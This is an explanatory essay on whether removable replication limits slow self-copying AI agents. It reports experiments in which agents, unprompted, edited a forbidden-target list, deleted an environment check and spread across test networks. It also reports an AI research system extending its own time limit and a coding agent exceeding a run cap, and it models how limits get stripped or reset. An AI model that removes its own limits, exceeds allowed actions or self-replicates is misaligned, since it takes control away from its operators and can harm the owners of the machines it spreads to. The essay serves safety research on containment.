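# Whether easily removed replication limits still help against self-copying AI agents

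## What is a replication limit, and why is a built-in one easy to defeat?

A replication limit caps how far a self-copying program may spread. It can restrict the number of copies, the number of copying steps between the first program and the latest one, or how long any copy may run. Engineers have long used a limit of this kind to keep stray data from circling the internet forever, and some proposals for containing AI build one into the AI system itself. A capable system can delete a built-in limit, and people disagree about whether the limit is then worthless or still has some smaller use.

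An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it take actions such as running commands, moving files and calling other services. A self-copying agent can set up a working copy of itself on another machine, with either its model or access to one. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the agent must deploy a complete, functional replica without human supervision, and the replica must include model weights, application code and a runtime environment. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced and that determine how the model responds. The application code, often called a harness, is the surrounding program that passes the model its instructions and carries out its commands. The runtime environment is everything else the weights and code need to run, such as software libraries and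 settings.

Agents can already do this under test conditions. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI capabilities, reported in 2026 that agents had copied model weights, harness and prompt (the written instructions) onto other machines in a test network. Success rates ranged from 6% to 81%, depending on the model and the target, and a successful replica could repeat the process. Some of these copies don't meet the strict definition, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, where the models can't reach them. The testers had those agents install the weights of Qwen, a freely downloadable model, instead, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The looser definition is better for studying limits, since a program that calls a model elsewhere can spread just as well as one that carries its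 own.

Copying is also a chain of tasks. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides it into obtaining resources, getting the model weights out, setting up the replica on new hardware, and keeping it running there for long periods. A replication limit adds a condition to that chain, and its effectiveness depends on whether the agent itself controls that condition.

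### Hop limits, budgets, expiry dates and lifetimes

The simplest limit counts generations. An agent's generation is the number of copying steps between it and the first agent of its line; Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, number the machines their experimental worm reached in this way, starting from zero. A hop limit is a number that falls by one at each copying. At zero the agent may not copy itself again. Suppose the first agent starts with a hop limit of 3 and every agent that may copy itself does so twice:

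| Generation | Number carried | May it copy itself? | Agents in this generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | yes | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | no | 8 |

The line stops at generation 3 with 15 agents in all. A hop limit caps the number of generations but not the number of copies each agent makes. With *b* copies per agent, a hop limit of *h* allows 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ʰ agents. If each agent makes ten copies instead of two, the same limit of 3 allows 1,111 agents.

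A copy budget counts copies, and it limits the total only if each parent gives its copies a share of what it has left. If every new agent instead starts with a fresh budget of two, the population doubles without end and no agent ever breaks a rule. Suppose the first agent has a budget of 14, makes two copies and gives each of them 6. Each of those makes two copies and gives each 2, and each of those makes two copies and gives them nothing. That again comes to 15 agents, but this time the total would stay the same however unevenly the agents split the budget.

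Every copy of an agent inherits the same expiry date, so the whole population stops on that day, however large it has grown, provided that the machines' clocks are right. A lifetime counter limits how long one agent runs, or how many actions or copies it makes. *A Self-Replication Basis for Designing Complex Agents* (2018), a study in artificial life, gives each simulated agent a "generation lifetime", a limited number of generations in which it may replicate. When that number reaches zero, the simulation removes the agent. The agent cannot prevent this, so its counter is a much stronger limit than the same counter in an agent's own files.

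### Three ways to lose the limit

A replication limit is built in when both the number and the check are in code or data that the agent carries and can change. For example, a hop limit might be stored in a settings file beside the agent's program, which reads the file before making each copy. An agent that can install software on another machine can usually edit a file on its own machine.

The limit fails if the agent deletes the check, because nothing then reads the number, even though it may still be in the file. The limit also fails if the check stays but the number is reset to 3 before it reaches zero. This can happen by accident. A badly written program that loads its default settings every time it starts will begin at 3 in each generation, and nobody may notice until there are many copies.

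A third way to get around the limit leaves the original agent unchanged. The agent builds a new agent from a downloadable model and a newly written program, neither of which ever contained a counter. Inspecting the parent would show its limit intact. In the Palisade tests, the new agent had a different model but the same harness and prompt. When Claude installed Qwen's weights on another machine, any restraint that training had put into Claude's own weights stayed behind, but a counter in the harness would have been copied with the harness.

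Any of these failures matters far more in a self-copying program than in an ordinary one, because a copy includes any changes made to its parent. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added a short piece of code to an agent's start script, let the agent copy itself, and then shut the original down. The surviving replica had the same code in its own start script. The researchers added code rather than removing it, but a removal would be copied in the same way. An agent stripped of its replication limit makes copies without one, and later generations have no limit to restore unless someone repairs them from outside.

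A reset passes down less reliably than stripping out the limit, which has to be done only once. If an agent at zero sets its number back to 3 once and its descendants leave the number alone, the line gains three more generations and stops. It continues indefinitely only if the descendants keep repeating the reset. They may well do so, since they usually share the parent's model and instructions.

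A built-in limit therefore has to survive every copying, because losing it once is enough for a line to escape. In the table's example there are 14 copyings. If each carries a 1% chance that the limit is lost, the chance that at least one line escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. With ten copies per agent there are 1,110 copyings, and the chance that none of them loses the limit is about one in 70,000. These figures assume that the copyings are independent. Copies of one model in similar circumstances probably behave alike, so the true outcome may be closer to either all of them losing the limit or none. Lines that keep the limit end at generation 3, so every agent still copying after that descends from one that lost it.

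### Why the same idea works for internet packets

Hop limits have worked for decades on the internet. Data travels in small blocks called packets, which machines called routers pass from one to the next. If the routers' settings are wrong, a packet can travel in a loop. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981), the specification that defines the packet's format, therefore gives every packet a field called time to live. The sender fills in a number, which cannot exceed 255 because the field is eight bits long. The number is defined in seconds, but every module that processes the packet must lower it by at least one, even if processing takes less than a second, so in practice it counts hops. If the number reaches zero before the packet arrives, the module processing the packet must destroy it.

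*Time to Live*, an entry in the online internet encyclopedia Connected, gives a later and more precise version of the rule. A router must not forward a packet whose number is zero, but it must still try to accept one addressed to the router itself. Similarly, an agent whose number is zero may keep working but must not copy itself.

A packet carries its hop limit inside it, just as an agent carries its counter, so where the number is stored doesn't explain why the packet's limit is harder to defeat. Routers enforce that limit by lowering the number at each hop and refusing to forward the packet once it runs out. The packet runs no code, so it can't change the number or move without a router. An agent does run code and can change its own counter, like a train passenger who has been given the conductor's ticket punch.

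An external limit is one that a system beyond the agent's reach stores and enforces, while a built-in limit depends on the agent's own code or data. A limit described as external may still be built-in. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report on advanced models, warns of agents that disregard "external constraints such as resource quotas or anti-proliferation instructions". A quota that a cloud provider enforces is external. But an instruction not to proliferate is a built-in limit if it relies only on the agent's compliance, and it is an especially weak one because the agent can ignore it without editing anything.

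The comparison with packets is imperfect because time to live limits how far one packet can travel, but the sender can always send another with a fresh number. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have crossed the internet in packets that all obeyed the rule, because each infected machine sent new ones. A self-copying agent is in the sender's position, so a hop limit would bind it only if something outside the agent checked every attempt to copy and could refuse it, as routers do with packets. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) used a similar control, a cap on total activations, to contain a simulated population of agents.

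In a podcast interview, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain nonetheless suggested applying the idea to agents by giving them a time to live. After a certain number of steps, an agent should "chill out until it is reanimated through human intervention or something". He was worried about agents that keep running after somebody starts them and forgets about them. He left open who would count the steps. The limit would be external if a network or hosting company counted them, but built-in if the agent counted its own, and then it could fail in all the ways the settings file can.

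### What the two sides claim

One view is that a limit contains nothing if the agent it applies to can edit it, because containment must hold against the worst agent that might be inside, and that agent will edit the file. Hiding the counter or scattering it through the program only changes how long the editing takes. Guan and colleagues come close to this position in the published questions and answers on their worm, where they say that whoever fully controls the machine running a downloadable model can get around the model's guardrails. They are writing about safety training, though, not hop limits. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues more mildly that changing how agents behave is useful but does not fully settle how they will deal with one another and with everyone else, which also requires protocols and systems outside the agents.

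The other side mostly concedes the point about the worst agent and claims three lesser benefits.

The limit may make an agent's spread slower or harder, but not impossible. Finding and removing the limit requires some time, skill or risk, and defenders can use the time.

A built-in limit may also stop accidents and weak agents. A program stuck in a faulty loop won't try to remove the limit, and a clumsy agent may try and fail. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a voluntary file listing what visiting agents may do on a website could help substantially, even though agents can ignore it, because on most of the web the problem is ambiguity rather than malice.

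Removing the limit may also leave a visible sign. If ordinary agents carry a small number, an agent with no number or an absurdly large one stands out. Zittrain noted of his own proposal that a label allowing a million steps would make an observer wonder what the agent was up to. This helps only if someone is watching and the label is hard to forge, because an agent that has stripped its real limit could still display a modest number.

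The sides disagree partly over the word "contain", and they could settle that part by agreeing not to use it. The rest of the disagreement is factual and depends on the removal rate, which is the chance that an agent strips or resets its limit on a given occasion when it copies itself or encounters the limit. If nearly every agent that can copy itself can also strip the counter, and does so whenever the counter gets in its way, the three benefits are very small. The benefits could be considerable if many agents copy themselves but leave the counter alone, either because they can't remove it or because nothing prompts them to try.

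As of October 2026, searches show no published test of a hop counter inside a self-copying AI agent. AI Replication Sandbox's *Threat Model & Limitations* describes the nearest thing, a research simulation in which a trusted controller limits the number of generations and copies and enforces a wait between copyings. The controller also checks a cryptographic signature on each new worker's credentials so that a worker cannot secretly raise its own allowance. This design places the limit outside the workers, but in the simulation the controller and workers all run inside one Python process, where, according to the documentation, workers can technically bypass the system that manages them.

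## Do AI agents remove built-in limits that get in their way?

No one has published a test of a hop counter, so the case against built-in limits rests on an argument about agents' skill and a few instances in which AI systems changed other restrictions they could access.

### Why ordinary troubleshooting may be enough

Software often fails on an unfamiliar machine because a library is missing, a file is in the wrong place, or the operating system denies permission. To spread, a self-copying agent has to fix such faults, and it does so much as a human technician would, by reading the error message, looking for the cause, changing something and trying again. A hop counter at zero also makes the copy fail, probably with an error message. The agent can treat this as another fault and, if the counter is in a file it can edit, fix it by editing the file.

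An agent can remove a replication limit without wanting to escape. Suppose a company asks an agent to install a monitoring program on all 40 computers in an office. The agent copies itself to several machines and lets each copy handle the machines nearby. Every copy carries a hop limit, which reaches zero with 12 computers still to do. An agent that raises the limit and carries on is finishing its assigned job, and it might even mention the change in its report.

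Removing a check may also take less skill than copying. To make a working copy, an agent must get many things right on an unfamiliar machine, while removing a check only requires that it stay deleted. If so, the limit stops agents that lacked the skill to spread far anyway, but not the capable ones.

How much a replication limit helps depends on whether agents actually remove it, not only on whether they can. A model that reads English can distinguish an error about a missing library from a message that it has reached its replication limit. If it was trained to respect its operators' restrictions, it may stop there and ask for permission. Researchers would have to observe agents to find out how often they stop and how often they remove the limit.

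### The Toronto worm

The most relevant observations come from a June 2026 preprint by Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto. They released their experimental worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 other virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run as programs on a real one. The network included Linux and Windows servers and stand-ins for devices such as printers and cameras. The researchers planted at least one security weakness in each of the 33 machines and installed no defensive software. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and gave the agents no human help.

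For its reasoning, the worm used a 2025 open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The model fits on one GPU, the type of chip that usually runs AI models, and the researchers used it without further training. Over 15 runs, the worm made 306 successful copies of itself, spreading to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. It took about five days to reach half the network. The lines of copies ran to 5.1 generations on average, and the longest, reached in only two runs, had 7.

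The agents were more persistent than skilful. They identified the right weakness in 785 attempts and gained administrator control of the machine in 346 of those. Copying then succeeded 88% of the time, but the researchers had supplied ready-made tools for packaging and launching a copy, because the model kept making mistakes when it set up software from scratch. The model stepped in when those tools failed, for example because of a refused permission or a mismatched library. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the troubleshooting argument, because the model had modest skills and much of what it contributed to copying was fixing faults.

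One of those faults occurred because the researchers forgot to put a security certificate in one software environment, which made downloads fail there. An agent diagnosed the problem and found another way to install what it needed, although its instructions didn't cover such problems.

In the main runs, all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs, so copying mostly meant moving the harness. In a separate test where the target machines had their own GPUs, agents also set up a working copy of the model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

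### The two checks that agents edited

Guan and colleagues report that, without being asked, agents edited two of the restrictions in the worm's code.

One built-in limit was a list of forbidden targets. Whenever an agent picked a new machine, it checked the list and had to pick again if the machine was on it. The researchers could use the list to protect machines they needed for debugging or monitoring. At various points in the experiments, agents found the list while it was working as intended and removed the address of a machine they planned to attack.

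The other was a check that the program was running inside a virtual machine, as it would be in the test environment. It was meant to keep the worm from running if somebody accidentally launched it on an ordinary laptop or server. In early experiments, the check failed to recognize virtual machines running two operating systems, which six of the 33 machines in the published inventory use. New copies on those machines therefore shut down at startup even though they were inside virtual machines. This was a false stop, meaning that a limit halted an agent that was doing what its operators wanted. Several times, the parent agent removed the check from the failed copy and tried again, and the copy ran.

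The edit to the environment check fits the troubleshooting argument closely, because a copy crashed and the parent repaired it. The edit to the target list fits less well, because the list hadn't failed. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* gives both edits as examples of the worm diagnosing unexpected failures and working around them, but according to the preprint's appendix, agents rewrote the list before it had blocked them. The main text describes the agents' changes to their own code more loosely, as responses to failed attempts. If the appendix is right, some agents removed an obstacle they had only read about, so a limit may not have to block an agent before the agent removes it.

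The environment check also shows that locking a hop counter into the first agent would protect the counter for one generation at most. The researchers had made the first agent's code read-only, and software outside its virtual machine enforced this. But later copies could change their own code, and a parent could change the code of a copy it had just installed.

Guan and colleagues concluded that "agent-controlled code must never be trusted to enforce its own sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it. Anticipating this problem, they ran the restrictions they relied on in the hypervisor, the software that operates the virtual machines, where the agents could neither see nor change them. When an agent removed an address from the list, the outer layer still intercepted its traffic, and the researchers observed no breach. They had never counted the environment check as a security measure,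 because anyone with the source code could remove it.

In two runs, agents also set up a copy to restart automatically if something stopped it. Nobody had asked for this either, and it didn't count toward success in the experiment. Automatic restarts matter for lifetime counters because the limit only pauses a program that restarts with a fresh counter.

### Would the same agents have removed a hop counter?

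The agents probably could have removed a hop counter, since they found and changed other restrictions in their own code. This shows that a built-in limit can't contain a self-copying agent by itself, even when the model is small enough to run on one GPU. How often an agent would remove the limit is still unknown from this evidence.

The preprint gives no removal rate. It reports that agents removed one check on "several occasions" and the other at "various points", but it doesn't count the times a check stood in an agent's way and the agent left it alone. The appendix collects behavior that the researchers found interesting, so it probably leaves out agents that obeyed a check. The published account is therefore consistent with very different rates. Suppose, for illustration, that agents edited the list of targets five times during the main runs. The removal rate would be less than 2% measured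 against 306 copies, but 100% per encounter if agents wanted a forbidden machine only those five times.

For a hop limit, the rate per encounter is more useful because the counter blocks no agent until it reaches zero. How many agents encounter the limit depends on the starting number. Fourteen of the 15 runs went beyond generation 3, so a hop limit of 3 would have blocked at least one agent in each of those runs. A hop limit of 7 would not have prevented any of the recorded copies. If eight agents reach zero and each has an independent 10% chance of removing the counter, the chance that at least one does so is 57%.

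A single agent that has lost its replication limit may be enough to keep a worm spreading. In a run that Guan and colleagues left out of their results, they had accidentally packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm, which spread very quickly. After 80 hours they shut the agents down by hand but missed one, and it started a second wave. The passwords made this much easier than it would normally be, but an agent without its limit is in the same position as the one they missed, because it can keep copying itself after the others have stopped.

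The worm had counters that tracked steps and failures, but not generations. Each phase of an attack had a step budget, and an agent that used it up had to move to the next phase or pick another target. A failure counter made the agent drop an approach after too many setbacks in a row. These counters regularly interrupted attacks the agent might have continued, yet the appendix describes no case of an agent editing one.

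The lack of reported edits to the counters is not enough to conclude that agents leave them alone. Spending the budget caused no crash or error message and only moved the agent to other work that served the same goal, so the agent had little to gain by raising it. The model may also not have known that the counters existed, because the harness showed it only selected information at each step. Or agents may have edited the counters without anyone recording it. If agents left the counters alone because they weren't an obstacle, a hop limit might last longer when an agent that reaches zero has other useful work to do, but a worm's only task is to spread.

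The worm's goal is another reason for caution. Guan and colleagues built it to take over as many machines as possible and gave it tools for doing so. Any limit on its spread conflicted with that goal, and it fully controlled the machines that held the limit. An agent that handles invoices or tests software usually has narrower permissions and little reason to copy itself, so it would meet a hop limit less often and might be unable to edit it. The researchers call the worm's edits "unprompted" because nobody asked for them, but that doesn't mean anybody had forbidden them. An agent clearly told to leave a limit alone might behave differently.

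Other features of the experiment could make it underestimate how often agents remove limits. A larger model should find a check more easily and break less code when editing it, although its developers may also have trained it more thoroughly to respect restrictions.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the artificial network as deliberately vulnerable, and treats the experiment as stronger evidence of autonomous adaptation than of covert operation. Weak defences helped the worm spread, so the figure of 20.4 machines is a poor guide to how far it would spread in a well-defended company. The artificial network matters less to whether agents remove built-in limits, because an agent's ability to edit its own code, or the code of a copy it has just installed, doesn't depend on the next machine's defences.

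### Cases before and since

A much-discussed earlier case involved a system built to do research, not to spread. In 2024 the company Sakana AI and two universities presented the AI Scientist, which used language models to propose research ideas in machine learning, write and run the experiments, and draft the papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that when some experiments ran past the researchers' time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior, that the system changed the limit from two hours to four.

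This case illustrates the troubleshooting argument, because the system had a task, a limit stopped it, and it edited the limit. It is weaker evidence that AI systems break rules than its reputation implies. The system's job was to edit experiment code, and the time limit it changed appears to have been in that code, although Sakana AI's description of it modifying and launching "its own execution script" suggests that it tampered with the machinery controlling it. Neither account mentions an instruction to leave the limit alone, so the system may have had no way to tell that it was not allowed to change this number, unlike the others in the file.

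The accounts also differ on how well the researchers had confined the system. The 2024 paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing", while the developers later recalled a controlled sandbox, in an account printed by Dharna and colleagues. In either case, the system could change the limit. The developers add that such attempts are "easy to spot and patch" at current capabilities, and they wonder what a more devious agent might try. They don't say how often the attempts occurred, and "some cases" is hard to interpret for a system that produced hundreds of papers in a week.

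A case from April 2026 involves a limit more like a counter. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) describes eleven experiments in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, tried to improve on published algorithms. The prompt allowed up to 20 runs. The agent titled plan 20 "Final Comprehensive Approach" and then kept experimenting. According to the paper, the agent put the performance goal above the cap, but it may instead have lost track of an instruction it had read many runs earlier. The limit was only a sentence in the prompt, and no code enforced it, so the agent could exceed it without removing or resetting anything. The limit resembles the anti-proliferation instruction discussed earlier.

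Restrictions can also disappear without any troubleshooting. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, had a language model write large numbers of small programs and kept those that scored well on a mathematical problem. One of its researchers, Alex Novikov, told Dharna and colleagues that the search ended up altering the stored answer the scoring code compared against, which made a good score easier to get. Something similar could happen to a hop limit if errors or small rewrites cause some copies to lose it.

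### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would put a hop counter in an agent's harness, start it at 2 or 3 so it runs out within a few generations, and record what each agent does at zero. The agent might stop, ask for permission, delete the counter, reset it, or build a new agent without one. The removal rate would be the share of agents that delete or reset the counter, among those that reach zero with a reason to make another copy. Testers should separately count new agents built without a counter.

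Testers should run the same model with the counter under different conditions. The model could have a goal of spreading in some runs and an ordinary task that needs one more copy in others. The counter could be an unexplained number in some runs and, in others, carry a note saying that it is a safety limit only a person may change. Some runs should also use a faulty counter that stops copies too early. The environment check in the Toronto experiment was faulty, so the edits to it can't show whether agents remove working limits as readily as broken ones.

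Testers would need many encounters to show convincingly that agents rarely remove a limit. If an agent's true removal rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no removal in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. After 15 encounters without a removal, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper bound below 1% takes about 300 encounters without a removal. Testers would also need many separate runs, because agents within one run share a model and often share information, so their encounters aren't independent. They would also have to follow each line of copies for several generations to see whether a removal is passed on and whether descendants repeat a reset.

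Guan and colleagues couldn't rely on the agents' own records because copies could change the code that wrote the logs, so they also inspected every machine from outside. A hop-limit test would need outside inspection to find altered counters, and an external limit to end the run if the built-in one failed.

An agent might also behave differently because it recognises the test. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Wilke and colleagues tried to stop simple self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. They tested every mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test environment and stop copying there. Those programs had no language model and couldn't edit the researchers' filter. But an AI agent might similarly leave its counter alone in an obvious test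 and remove it elsewhere, so such a test could underestimate the removal rate.

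## How much does a removable limit slow the spread?

Nobody has measured how often agents remove a hop limit, so any estimate of how much the limit delays spread depends on an assumed removal rate. Such estimates are still useful because some of their results hold for almost any rate.

### The cost of getting past a limit

A bank vault works if opening it takes longer than a burglar has before the police arrive. Security engineers call the effort needed to defeat a mechanism its work factor, and they judge the mechanism by comparing that effort with the attacker's resources. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), an early tutorial on computer security, discusses how far the idea applies to computers. It fits passwords well. Four lower-case letters allow 26⁴, or 456,976, combinations, so an attacker who tries one per second needs a little over five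 days to try them all. Adding a fifth letter multiplies that time by 26.

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the idea would apply as neatly elsewhere. Attackers in the 1970s often got into a computer by finding a software flaw instead of trying combinations, and nobody can calculate in advance how long finding a flaw will take.

A built-in hop counter has this problem in an extreme form, because there is nothing to search through. Removing the counter takes as long as an agent needs to notice it, understand it and edit the program without breaking it. No published experiment has timed this, but a capable model might need a few minutes, and a weak one might never manage it.

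Copying also means that a limit has to be removed only once in each lineage, because an agent that removes its counter passes the edited code to all its descendants. If the edit took an hour and the lineage later grew to 4,096 agents, the work would average less than a second per agent.

### The odds that a line escapes

The branching number is the average number of working copies each agent makes. A population can grow without end only if this number is above one. Suppose every agent makes exactly two working copies and the first agent starts with a hop limit of 5. The next five generations contain 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents, for a total of 62 copies, and the last 32 are at the limit.

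The limit can disappear by accident during any of the 62 copyings, or one of the last 32 agents can remove it when it gets in the way. If there are *n* such occasions and each carries an independent chance *r* of losing the limit, the chance of at least one unlimited line is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table compares the result with that for a hop limit of 3:

| | Hop limit 3 | Hop limit 5 |
|---|---|---|
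| Copies made | 14 | 62 |
| Agents that reach the limit | 8 | 32 |
| Chance of an unlimited line if each copying loses the limit with chance 1% | 13% | 46% |
| The same, with chance one in a million | 0.001% | 0.006% |
| Chance of an unlimited line if each agent at the limit removes it with chance 1% | 8% | 28% |
| The same, with chance 10% | 57% | 97% |

Accidental loss of the limit is easier to prevent than deliberate removal. Programs that transfer files can compare the copy with the original and reject a damaged one, which makes random errors very rare, but this check doesn't stop an agent that edits the file on purpose. With a hop limit of 5, agents at the limit would have to remove it less than once in about 3,200 encounters to keep the chance of an unlimited line below 1%. With a hop limit of 3, the figure is about once in 800, because fewer agents reach zero. The agents in the Toronto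 worm edited two other restrictions in their own code, so it would be rash to assume rates that low for an agent whose task is to spread.

An unlimited line may also die out by itself. Takashita simulated this with a Galton–Watson process, a model first used to study how family names die out. Each agent requested a fixed number of new agents, and the surrounding software approved each request independently with the same probability. With eight requests per agent, no population reached 100,000 when an average of 0.9 were approved. About 21% did at an average of 1.1, 65% at 1.5 and 97% at 3. So an agent that removes its limit but only just replaces itself will probably leave a short line. In the worked example, every agent makes exactly two copies, so no unlimited line dies out.

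The threshold of one also applies if agents reset the counter but never strip it. An agent that resets its counter from zero to 5 eventually has 32 descendants at zero. If each of those has a 10% chance of resetting its own counter, an average of 3.2 will do so, and the population can grow without end. With a hop limit of 3, the average is only 0.8, so the population eventually dies out. Resets can sustain the spread only if the chance of a reset is above 1 in 32 for a hop limit of 5, or 1 in 8 for a hop limit of 3. This advantage of a low hop limit disappears if agents reset the counter to a higher number or delete it.

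### Copies that act alike

The table treats the choices of the 32 agents at the limit as independent one-in-ten chances, but copies of one model are likely to make the same choice when they find the same counter in the same file.

If the copies always act alike, with a 10% chance that they all remove the limit, the average removal rate is still 10%, but the chance of an unlimited line falls from 97% to 10%. If they do remove it, however, all 32 continue, compared with an average of about three when they act independently.

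Real copies are probably somewhere in between. For example, the removal rate might be 20% in half of all deployments and zero in the other half, perhaps because operators word the task differently. The average is still 10%, but the chance of an unlimited line is about 50%.

If copies always act alike, lowering the hop limit from 5 to 3 doesn't reduce the chance of escape, because eight copies making the same decision are no more likely to escape than one. How this model reacts to this counter then matters much more than how many copies encounter it.

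Some evidence suggests that shared conditions have a large effect. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Palisade Research results mentioned earlier, reports how often models refused to carry out the attack. The model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first target (62%), in none of 114 against the second, and in 327 of 421 at the third stage (78%). If every run had carried the same independent chance of refusal, about 61% overall, 114 runs without a refusal would have been practically impossible. Something common to the runs within each experiment must have affected them together. The published figures don't identify the cause, because the targets differed and the researchers used 22 versions of the prompt across the study. Refusing an attack is a different decision from leaving a counter alone,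 but both depend on how a model interprets its situation.

### A delay paid once and a delay paid at every copying

Suppose each generation takes an hour, so the newest generation doubles in size every hour. After 12 hours it contains 2¹², or 4,096, agents. Now suppose all the agents at the hop limit remove it, which takes them an hour. Their descendants inherit the code without the limit and lose no more time, so after 12 hours the newest generation has 2,048 agents.

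If every copying took an extra hour, each generation would take two hours and the newest would have only 64 agents. The difference between a one-time delay and a recurring one grows quickly:

| Time since the first agent started | No delay | One hour, once | An extra hour at every copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| 12 hours | 4,096 | 2,048 | 64 |
| 24 hours | 16,777,216 | 8,388,608 | 4,096 |

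With the one-time delay, the population is always an hour behind where it would have been. If the number of vulnerable machines is limited, the agents still reach all of them, but an hour later. The recurring delay lowers the growth rate, so the population falls further behind with each generation.

A built-in limit delays an agent only once, for as long as the agent takes to remove it. This probably takes less than an hour. If it takes five minutes, the population at any later moment is only about 6% smaller than it would have been without a limit.

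Resetting the counter is slower for the agents, because they have to repeat it every five generations. If each reset takes an hour, the newest generation has 1,024 agents after 12 hours. An agent can avoid most of this delay by setting the counter to a very large number the first time.

A limit may also slow the spread because some agents obey it. If only a tenth of the 32 agents at the limit remove it, about three continue copying themselves, and they need 3.3 generations to make up the lost numbers. If only one removes it, that agent needs five generations to produce 32 agents again. A hop limit of 5 that fails can therefore delay the spread by at most five generations plus the time spent removing the limit, or about six hours at one generation an hour. If the copies act alike and all remove the limit, the only delay is the time spent removing it.

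A delay recurs with each copy only if it comes from something the agents can't change once and pass on. An external limit that delayed each copy by an hour would keep doing so for as long as the agents couldn't get past it. The size of the model also delays each copy. Copying the Qwen3.5-122B-A10B weights means moving about 119 gigabytes, which takes roughly 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and 2 hours 39 minutes at a tenth of that speed. If a generation otherwise takes an hour, the slower connection leaves time for only three complete generations in 12 hours, with eight agents in the newest. Model size causes much less delay for an agent that copies only its harness and calls a model elsewhere, because a harness is far smaller.

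### How fast agents have copied themselves in tests

Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an hour per generation is at the slow end of their range. In one experiment, they set up four virtual machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to an agent on the first. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU. It broke into the second machine, installed a working copy of its weights and harness there and started the copy, which did the same to the third machine. The chain reached the fourth machine without human help after 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes per replication.

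The researchers stopped the experiment there, with the last copy still working. A hop limit of 3 would have allowed every copy in that chain. At the same pace, a hop limit of 5 wouldn't block an agent until about four and a half hours after the start, and any delay from having to remove the limit would begin only then.

The chain shows how long a generation can take, but not the branching number, because each agent had only one machine to attack. The success rates of single attempts give a better idea of the branching number. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working replica in 2 of 36 attempts (6%), Claude Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37 (16%), and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 29 of 36 (81%). These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, and they measure how well Claude could install Qwen's weights, not its own.

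If every attempt took an hour, whether or not it succeeded, an agent using Opus 4 would need about 18 hours on average to make one copy, while an agent using Opus 4.6 would need about an hour and a quarter. The older model's failures would repeatedly delay copying, and less than a year of progress removed most of that delay. Having to strip a counter would not come close to restoring it, even if that took an hour, because the agents would only have to do it once.

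The open-weight model did much worse at later steps in a chain. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attacked the next target themselves, they produced a working replica in 9% of attempts, and at the third stage in 6% of attempts that the model didn't refuse. At 9%, an agent must make at least 12 attempts for its branching number to exceed one, and at 6% it needs about 17. An agent that runs out of targets before then would die out even without a hop limit. The study counted an attempt as successful if the replica answered requests, even if it couldn't copy itself, so the 81% for Opus 4.6 probably overstates how often its copies would have continued the spread.

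Palisade Research also built a public simulator that uses the measured times and success rates to model population growth. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the simulated Opus agents made 13,000 copies in 12 hours. That equals doubling about every 53 minutes. A one-time delay of an hour would reduce the 12-hour total to roughly 5,900, and an extra hour at every doubling would reduce it to about 84.

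The researchers present the 13,000 as an upper limit. The simulation assumes an endless supply of targets as weak as those in the laboratory. Each laboratory machine had one planted weakness and no defensive software, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack. Agents outside the laboratory would first have to find vulnerable machines with enough GPU memory, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly".

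Other estimates of the pace are much slower. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half its network, or a little more than a day per doubling. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. They estimate that the models might then have "a doubling time of days".

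That forecast depends on small models improving at their past rate. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) could already complete many of the separate steps, but they made mistakes when combining them. Only larger models, GLM-5.2 and stronger, completed the whole process. They did so in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

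### When defenders can use the delay

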